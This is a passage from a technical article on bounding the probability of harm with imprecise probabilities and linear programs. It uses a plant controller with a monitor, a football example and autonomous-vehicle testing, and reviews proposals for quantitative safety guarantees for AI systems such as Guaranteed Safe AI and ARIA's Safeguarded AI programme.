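a + b + c + 2d ≤ 1.

Since the four probabilities add up to 1, d must be 0 and both rows must hold with equality. The credal set consists of the distribution with a = c = 1/2, the one with b = 3/4 and c = 1/4, and their mixtures. The gamble's expected value is 1 under the first and 2 under the second, so its upper expected value is 2.

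Suppose the coefficient 2/3 increases by a tiny ε. The combined row gains the term εb, which forces b to be 0. Only the first distribution remains, and the answer falls from 2 to 1 however small ε is. The paper prints the change as a decrease, but a decrease would leave the answer at 2. Halving the gamble gives the indicator of the event that the second or third outcome occurs. If that event is harm, the tiny change cuts its upper probability from 1 to 1/2.

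Troffaes and Hable also show that an unstable program is always close to an inconsistent one. In the example, lowering the limit of 1/2 by any amount leaves no distribution that satisfies the constraints. A consistency check that only just succeeds is therefore a reason to test stability.

Their first remedy is to rewrite the program without changing its credal set. For example, an exact probability can be entered as one equation, as advised earlier, instead of as a pair of equal limits, which no distribution can satisfy strictly. A stable rewriting exists exactly when every outcome has a positive upper probability.

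The four-outcome example cannot be rewritten in a stable form while the fourth outcome is on the list, because d must be 0. If the modeller deletes that outcome, the single equation a + (2/3)b = 1/2 can replace both rows, and small changes then have small effects. But the people who supplied the assessments may not have meant to state an equation or exclude an outcome. Troffaes and Hable consider it mandatory to check that those people agree.

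They recommend that a modeller in doubt loosen the assessments by moving each limit a fraction α of the way towards the highest value its gamble can take. Any positive α makes the program stable, but α must be large compared with the possible errors. In the four-outcome example, the answer stays near 1 if α is much smaller than ε and returns to about 2 if α is much larger.

This remedy errs toward overstating the probability of harm, and it can raise the bound by a large proportion when harm is rare. The plant doesn't need it, and even α = 0.001 would raise its bound from 0.011 to about 0.0129.

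When someone insists on keeping certain values exact, Troffaes and Hable suggest moving each value slightly towards the gamble's average over all outcomes, which guarantees that a stable rewriting exists. This is less suitable for a harm bound because it can tighten a limit. For example, a limit of 0.9 on an event containing half the outcomes would move down towards 0.5, and the new limit might exclude the true distribution.

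### Assessments left out

Suppose that one correct distribution P* exists and satisfies all the stated assessments. Let C be their credal set, and let C′ be the set that remains after the modeller adds another assessment. Every distribution in C′ is also in C. If the new assessment is true, P* belongs to both sets, so

P*(H) ≤ max over C′ of P(H) ≤ max over C of P(H).

Both maxima are valid upper bounds, and leaving out the assessment can only loosen the bound. If the new assessment is false, P* is not in C′, and the first inequality may fail.

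For example, the engineers might add the assessment that the monitor is down for at most a tenth of faulty commands, so that P(M | F) ≤ 0.1. As calculated below, this lowers the upper probability to 0.0038. But if a shared power supply makes the plant behave like its worst case, the true probability of harm is 0.011, almost three times that bound. Engineers who doubt the figure of 0.1 could leave it out or enter a looser one, such as 0.3, which would give a bound of 0.0074.

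An extra assessment leaves the bound unchanged if the worst-case distribution already satisfies it. Otherwise, the modeller must solve the program again.

In the plant's worst case, the monitor is down for half of all faulty commands, since P(M | F) = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. An assessment that P(M | F) is at most 0.6 is therefore idle. A limit of 0.1 excludes the worst case. Faults and outages can then coincide with probability at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the earlier formula gives

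P(H) ≤ 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0038.

Assuming full independence would lower the bound to 0.00218. The weaker assessment gives about four fifths of that reduction, even though it allows the outage rate among faulty commands to be ten times the limit for all commands.

Excluding the worst case that a solver reports doesn't always lower the bound, because other distributions may give the same value. In the earlier model with 30 components, one worst case divides the components into ten groups of three. Suppose an engineer shows that the components in the first group can never all fail together. That rules out the reported distribution, but a distribution that groups the components differently still gives 0.1.

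The plant has only one worst case. The plant's certificate exceeds the requirement in the second and fifth outcomes, so any worst case must give them probability 0. All three multipliers are positive, so any worst case must also meet all three limits exactly, and these conditions determine the other four probabilities. Because there is only one worst case, adding any assessment that it violates lowers the plant's bound.

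An assessment that is idle for one question may matter for another. A lower limit of 0.015 on the fault rate doesn't change the upper probability of harm, because the worst case has a fault rate of 0.02. But it lowers the upper probability of harm *given* a fault, from 1 to 0.70. A modeller who discards idle assessments should keep a record of them in case the question changes.

### Ten vague answers about football

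In the earlier football tournament example from Walley and colleagues, 27 exact probabilities limited X's chance of winning to between 0.325 and 0.53. The table lists the lower and upper bounds that the forecaster then added for the five tied patterns.

| Results | Probability | X's chance of winning the tournament | Contribution to the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y draw, and both beat Z | 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.035 |
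| All three matches are draws | 0.035 | 0 to 1 | 0.035 |
| Y beats X, X beats Z, Z beats Y | 0.04 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.016 |
| X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X | 0.04 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 0.010 |
| X beats Y, Z beats Y, X and Z draw | 0.02 | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.003 |

Multiplying each upper bound by the probability of its pattern and adding the 0.325 gives an upper probability of 0.4945. The same calculation with the lower bounds gives a lower probability of 0.3955. The interval is less than half as wide as before, although three of the ten new bounds are 0 or 1 and add no information.

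The last column multiplies the width of each range by the probability of its pattern, and the five results add up to the remaining gap of 0.099. The forecaster's ranges are widest where all three matches are draws, but a better estimate for the first pattern could narrow the gap just as much because that pattern is twice as likely. More precise ranges for the last pattern would hardly change it. Refining the 27 exact probabilities would not narrow the gap if they are right, because the remaining uncertainty is entirely about ties.

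The same approach works for other harm events. The modeller divides the situation into cases, sets aside those in which harm is certain or impossible, and asks experts about the rest, starting with those that could contribute most to the bound.

### Choosing what to measure next

In *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions*, Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012) propose that the best next experiment is the one that would change the bound most. Nobody knows the result in advance, so a modeller has to compute the bound for several plausible results. The table gives these bounds for the plant, with each finding added separately to the original assessments.

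| Possible finding | Value in the worst case | New upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is down for at most 0.6 of faulty commands | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| The monitor is down for at least 0.001 of all commands | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Harm follows at most 0.05 of faulty commands when the monitor is up | 0.1 | 0.0105 |
| At most 0.01 of commands are faulty | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| The monitor is down for at most 0.005 of all commands | 0.01 | 0.0065 |
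| Harm follows at most 0.5 of faulty commands during outages | 1 | 0.006 |
| The monitor is down for at most 0.1 of faulty commands | 0.5 | 0.0038 |

The most valuable findings concern two quantities missing from the original assessments, the overlap between faults and outages and the danger of a faulty command during an outage. The worst-case distribution points to both by showing which coincidences produce the harm. A list of multipliers would miss them because it covers only the assessments already in the program.

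The amount of testing needed to support an assessment also matters. If a random sample of 29 faulty commands contains none sent during an outage, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that P(M | F) is at most 0.1. At a fault rate of 2%, finding 29 faulty commands takes about 1,450 commands on average. Injecting faults would be quicker, but injected faults don't come from the shared power supply or any other common cause, so they can't be used to estimate how often natural faults coincide with outages.

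The ranking changes after each finding. Once the engineers know that P(M | F) is at most 0.1, halving the outage limit no longer lowers the bound, because the new worst case requires outages for only 0.2% of commands. The same change would have cut the original bound to 0.0065. Halving the fault limit would have lowered the original bound only to 0.010, but it now halves the bound from 0.0038 to 0.0019.

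Owhadi and colleagues report a similar effect for systems whose response is imperfectly known. Uncertainty about an input may not contribute at all to uncertainty about the output, although standard sensitivity analysis assumes it does. Reducing the uncertainty about that input would then not change the bound.

In the main example from Sullivan and colleagues, only two of 32 observations determined the bound, and the other 30 could have been dropped without changing it. They use this to save work with large data sets by solving easier problems that include only some of the observations. For a linear program with many assessments, a similar procedure is:

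1. Solve the program with a few of the assessments.
2. Check the others against the worst-case distribution.
3. Add some of those it violates and solve again.
4. Stop when it violates none.

For the plant, a modeller could start with the fault limit and the limit on harm when the monitor is up. These two limits give an upper bound of 0.02 on the probability of harm, reached when the monitor is down for every faulty command. That case violates the outage limit, and adding this limit lowers the bound to its final value of 0.011.

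If the assessments are true, every intermediate answer is a valid upper bound, because leaving some assessments out cannot lower the bound, so the modeller can stop early. Column generation leaves out outcomes instead, so its unfinished answers may be too low.

A reassuring measurement doesn't always lower the bound. Sullivan and colleagues consider a system whose performance G depends on one input between 0 and 1, and which fails if G is 0 or less. The average of G is 1/2, and G never changes by more than the input does. If a test at input 1/2 measures G as 0.4, the upper probability of failure is 4/9, or about 0.44. A better result of 0.5 raises it to 0.5.

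This is because a higher value in the middle allows higher values elsewhere, so fewer successes are enough to produce the known average. But if the result is even slightly above 0.5, G can't reach 0 anywhere, and the upper probability of failure drops to 0. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because neither result gives a worse bound than the 0.5 obtained without the test.

### Outcomes left out

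Leaving out a true assessment cannot make the bound too low, but leaving out a possible outcome can. In the earlier case where sound commands can also cause harm, the plant's true upper probability is 1.

Suppose the engineers add the missing outcomes and find evidence that harm follows at most one sound command in a thousand, so that P(H | not F) ≤ 0.001. The upper probability is then

0.011 + 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.01198,

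since 98% of commands are sound in the worst case. This is only slightly above the original 0.011, but the engineers now need evidence for the new limit. They could get it, at 95% confidence, from a random sample of about 3,000 sound commands that caused no harm.

The new limit also needs to be accurate, because raising it by 0.001 adds 0.00098 to the bound. The same change to the limit on harm after a faulty command with the monitor up adds only 0.00001, because that limit applies to 1% of commands in the worst case.

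The dual solution shows which missing outcomes matter. The University of Washington lecture calls the corresponding calculation for a new product "pricing out". In its example, the manufacturer considers a new chip that would earn $2,110 per batch. At the current multipliers, the materials and machine time for a batch are worth $2,000, so producing the chip is worthwhile. The best plan includes five batches of the new chip and raises total profit by 5 × $110 = $550.

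For a missing harmful outcome, the modeller compares its total in the certificate with the required value of 1. The plant's list omits two such outcomes:

| Missing outcome | Total | Required | Shortfall | Upper probability if only this outcome is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound command, monitor up, harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound command, monitor down, harm | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

The second omission barely changes the bound because the outage limit already restricts that outcome. In the new worst case, all the outages fall on sound commands and cause harm, which contributes 0.01 to the probability of harm. A tenth of the faulty commands cause harm with the monitor up, which adds 0.002.

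If a missing outcome has probability at most e, adding it raises the bound by at most its shortfall times e. The engineers should therefore look first for evidence about harm from sound commands while the monitor is working. If the shortfall is 0 or negative, adding the outcome leaves the bound unchanged, so they don't need to prove it is impossible.

This calculation works only for outcomes that somebody has thought of. In a small model, the modeller can list every combination of the basic events and check those that the model excludes. In a larger model, the modeller can more easily list the statements that exclude outcomes, such as "only faulty commands cause harm", and remove each in turn, as with the numerical assessments. Removing the statement about faulty commands affects the plant's bound more than removing any one of its three numerical assessments.

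## Reviewing a harm bound computed for an AI system

The plant's engineers can count faulty commands and time the monitor's outages. The developers of a more general AI system may struggle even to list what could go wrong, and other people will want to check any bound they publish. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three components:

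- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves how well the system meets the specification according to the world model

One scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. A verifier at level 9 returns a sound bound, so the probability of failure under the world model is no higher than the stated figure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

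Natural extension could supply such a bound. The list of outcomes and the assessments would be the world model, and the harm event with a maximum acceptable probability would be the specification. The linear program and its dual certificate would serve as the verifier. The plant's certificate has three multipliers and six constraints to check, so it would qualify for level 10.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to represent Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can reasonably express as a probability. For human behaviour, they suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against every one. A linear program similarly allows for every possibility where an assessment is missing. Nobody stated how often harm follows a faulty command during an outage, so the plant's bound covers every possible frequency.

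The plant model represents the AI controller only through figures such as its fault rate. The linear program uses these figures without analysing the AI system, so someone has to establish them by other means.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched a programme in 2024 to develop this approach. Its first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed specifications, backed by checkable proofs. The thesis proposed developing modelling languages and proof checkers, adapting AI models to write the world models and proofs, and applying the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids.

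One possible specification was an upper bound on counterfactual harm, which is harm that would not have occurred if the AI system had done nothing. In a linear program, each outcome would have to include both what happens when the system acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing, like the patient types in the cholestyramine trial. Suppose harm would also occur with probability 0.011 if the plant's controller did nothing. The upper probability of counterfactual harm is still 0.011, because all the harm the controller causes might fall on occasions that would otherwise have been safe. Showing that a system is no more dangerous than inaction therefore doesn't lower this bound.

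By November 2025, ARIA had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Under the second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and cybersecurity became the first application. Ammann also thought early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the programme towards making society more resilient.

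Upper bounds on harm remain a goal. Ammann gives such a bound as an example of a specification, and wants to extend formal methods to "imprecise probabilistic models", the family that natural extension belongs to. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists imprecise probability among the theory group's areas of expertise.

None of these documents contains a harm bound computed by natural extension, and there may not yet be a published one for any deployed AI system. The closest calculation is probably the linear program that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to bound joint failures of four AI agents, but those failures were failed tasks in a benchmark. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that picks the action with the best worst-case expected reward over a set of models. They tested it only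 on very simple decision problems, and the agent uses the worst case to choose its own actions rather than to inform a reviewer.

### Where the assessments come from

| Source | Example for the plant | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Logical facts | A verified interlock blocks every command during an outage | The real interlock differs from the verified design |
| Test data | None of 149 randomly chosen commands was faulty, so at most 0.02 are | An unlucky sample, or a change in conditions |
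| Expert judgement | Operators prevent harm from at least half of the faulty commands sent during outages | The experts are mistaken |
| Learned predictors | An AI model predicts that harm follows at most a tenth of faulty commands when the monitor is up | Poor training data, approximation errors or a false modelling assumption |

Logical facts are the most certain, but a proof about software still depends on the hardware it runs on. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

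For test data, the chance of error is known if the sampling assumptions hold. If a failure has probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.02 and n = 149, this is just under 0.05, so 149 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 0.02 with 95% confidence. In an example, Dalrymple and colleagues infer that an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. By this formula, the million miles support that claim with only about 63% confidence, and 95% would require three million miles. They also point out that the inference could fail if other drivers became more aggressive around such vehicles.

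Expert judgement has no comparable error rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes formal methods for obtaining expert judgements, which analysts have used in nuclear risk assessments. These methods aim to make judgements transparent and reproducible, but they can't guarantee that the resulting number is correct. If experts can defend several values, the modeller should compute the bound for each.

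### Combining judgement with road tests

Conservative Bayesian inference combines expert judgement with test data. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which is a full distribution for the unknown failure rate before testing. The conservative version uses only the parts of the prior that an assessor can defend, and finds the lowest confidence that any compatible prior would give after the tests. This is in effect natural extension, where the outcome includes the failure rate and the observed event is the test record.

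Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to autonomous vehicles. They ask how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. The human rate p in the United States was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The assessor believes with probability θ that the vehicle's rate is no higher than a target r = p/100.

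In the worst case, the prior puts probability θ on exactly r and the rest just above p. Among the rates that meet the target, r makes a clean record least likely. Among the unacceptable rates, those closest to p make it most likely. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

θ(1 − r)ⁿ / (θ(1 − r)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Setting this to 0.95 gives n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − r).

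| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical test, from a RAND Corporation study | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

The saving at θ = 0.9 comes entirely from the prior belief, so a reviewer should ask what supports that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. No amount of fatality-free driving would support a claim that the rate is below r, because the assessor has stated no belief about how likely rates below r are.

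A single fatality changes the result substantially. The assessor then needs 3.88 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 per billion miles at θ = 0.9, compared with 243 million under the classical test. In the worst-case prior, the safe possibility is now no longer r but the lowest rate the assessor allows, one in 10¹⁵ miles, at which a fatality would be extremely unlikely. If the assessor allowed a rate of 0, no amount of further driving could restore any guaranteed confidence. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question may be too optimistic for another, so the assessor has to find it separately for each question.

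Salako and Muhammad show that a vague test record can also mislead. They consider a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. If the log also shows the type of failure, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, no number of further successes can restore it. A good monitor might almost never fail in that way, so the failure could mean that this monitor is bad. Leaving out part of an observation, unlike leaving out an assessment, changes the question being answered and can make the result look better than it should.

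### Assessments from learned predictors

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive harm bounds for a machine-learning system that weighs many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a posterior probability, which reflects the data seen so far, and predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The bound is the highest predicted probability of harm among the plausible theories.

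To find the plausible theories, the system ranks all the theories from most to least probable under the posterior. It divides each theory's probability by the sum of that probability and those ranked above it, and keeps the theory if the result is at least a chosen cutoff. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of running total | Predicted probability of harm |
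|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The average prediction is about 0.013. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps A, B and C and gives a bound of 0.05, while a cutoff of 0.01 also keeps D and gives 0.4. The theorem says that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

cutoff < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

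For 95% confidence with a cutoff of 0.01, the true theory must have had a prior probability above 0.2. A cutoff of 0.05 can't give 95% confidence this way, because the prior probability would have to exceed 1. The guarantee doesn't hold if the true theory isn't on the list. A separate result for independent observations from a fixed source has no cutoff, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify the amount.

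One test of the bound used a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and an excessive reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely reward rules, so 95% confidence requires a cutoff below about 0.00005. With very small cutoffs, a safeguard based on the bound rejected almost every action. With large cutoffs, the bound exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, but it was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. A reviewer should therefore check how accurate a predictor is for dangerous actions.

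*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor to approximate posterior probabilities without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. If the predictor's error is at most 0.02 with probability 95%, a prediction of 0.08 supports the conclusion that the posterior probability is at most 0.1, with the same confidence. But the posterior reflects only the available data and the prior, and the paper leaves open whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. Using 0.1 as a limit on the real frequency of harm therefore requires a further assumption.

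Another bound limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It multiplies two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, at any level of training loss. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the bound would be 0.0001. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them for a real system. The bound excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a reviewer has to consider those separately.

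### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that assessment i is false with probability at most δᵢ. By Boole's bound, the probability that at least one assessment is false is at most Σδᵢ, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are all true and the list of outcomes is complete, the harm bound holds. The bound therefore holds with confidence at least

1 − Σδᵢ.

Suppose the plant's limit on faulty commands has δ = 0.01 and the other two assessments have δ = 0.02 each. The bound of 0.011 then holds with at least 95% confidence, because the three δ values sum to 0.05. Only assessments with nonzero multipliers count toward the sum, so the certificate for the looser bound of 0.02, which uses only the fault limit, gives 99% confidence.

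If fifty assessments each have 95% confidence, the formula gives no overall guarantee. For 95% confidence overall, each assessment would need 99.9%. In a test without failures, this takes only about 2.3 times as many trials as 95% does, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Assessments that depend on the same possible error share a single δ. For example, the theorem with the cutoff covers all actions and times at once, so a hundred bounds from one such predictor add only one δ to the sum.

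Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar calculation for a world model that may go wrong at each of n steps. If the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given no earlier error, the model stays correct with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.905, while subtracting the sum of the per-step error bounds from 1 gives 0.9.

A confidence level of 95% can leave more risk than the bound suggests. If the δᵢ are probabilities that the assessments are false, and harm might be certain when any of them is, the overall probability of harm could be as high as 0.95 × 0.011 + 0.05 ≈ 0.06. The looser certificate helps here, because the probability of harm is at most 0.02 as long as the fault limit is true. The overall figure is then at most

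0.95 × 0.011 + 0.04 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.021.

Almost half of this comes from the 1% doubt about the fault limit. If the claimed bound were one in a million, such doubts would matter far more than the bound.

This last calculation requires Bayesian probabilities. Classical confidence measures how often a testing method would go wrong over many samples, and Zhao and colleagues stress that Bayesian probability means something very different. If the assessments include both kinds, the developer can add up the δᵢ for the tests and state the result as conditional on the expert judgements being true.

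### The objection about world models

A critic could object that most of the difficulty is in getting a world model that makes useful predictions, and that being cautious doesn't produce one. Suppose an AI system gives advice to the public. A modeller could list two outcomes, "the advice leads to serious harm" and "it does not", and make no assessments of their probability. The upper probability of harm would then be 1, which is valid but useless. To lower it, the modeller must know something about how people use the advice.

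Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a strong version of this objection, which is that the world may be too complex, even in principle, to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This protects against false confidence, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong enough to justify deployment.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but a planner only has to predict the effects of the plan it chooses, while a safety guarantee must cover every action the system might take. The necessary model might also exist only inside an AI system, in a form that nobody can inspect. They acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and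 interpretability when modelling people.

Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. A developer who relies on tests, for example, assumes that conditions during deployment will resemble those during testing. Other people can challenge assumptions that are stated, though stated assumptions may still be false.

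ARIA's choice of applications suggests that the objection matters in practice. The first thesis favoured problems that scientists already understand and that don't depend too sensitively on starting conditions. Ammann begins with software, and suggests that scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to be checked for consistency rather than proved correct. Harm bounds will probably be most useful first for systems like the plant controller, which have a narrow task and a limited number of ways to cause harm.

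### What a reviewer should receive

A reviewer needs five items from the developer:

| Item | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The list of outcomes, with a reason for each exclusion | Look for ways harm could occur that the list omits |
| The assessments, each with its source, date, conditions and δᵢ | Check the evidence, and look for errors that several assessments share |
| The dual certificate | Confirm the bound without trusting the solver |
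| A worst-case distribution | Confirm that the assessments are consistent and the bound is sharp, and judge whether the scenario is plausible |
| A leave-one-out table, with the bound after removing each assessment and each group from one source | Find the bound that remains after rejecting a source |

The first two items need the most attention from people who know the system, because a computer can check the certificate and the distribution. For the plant, the reviewer would ask why a sound command can't cause harm, and whether the controller and the monitor share a power supply.
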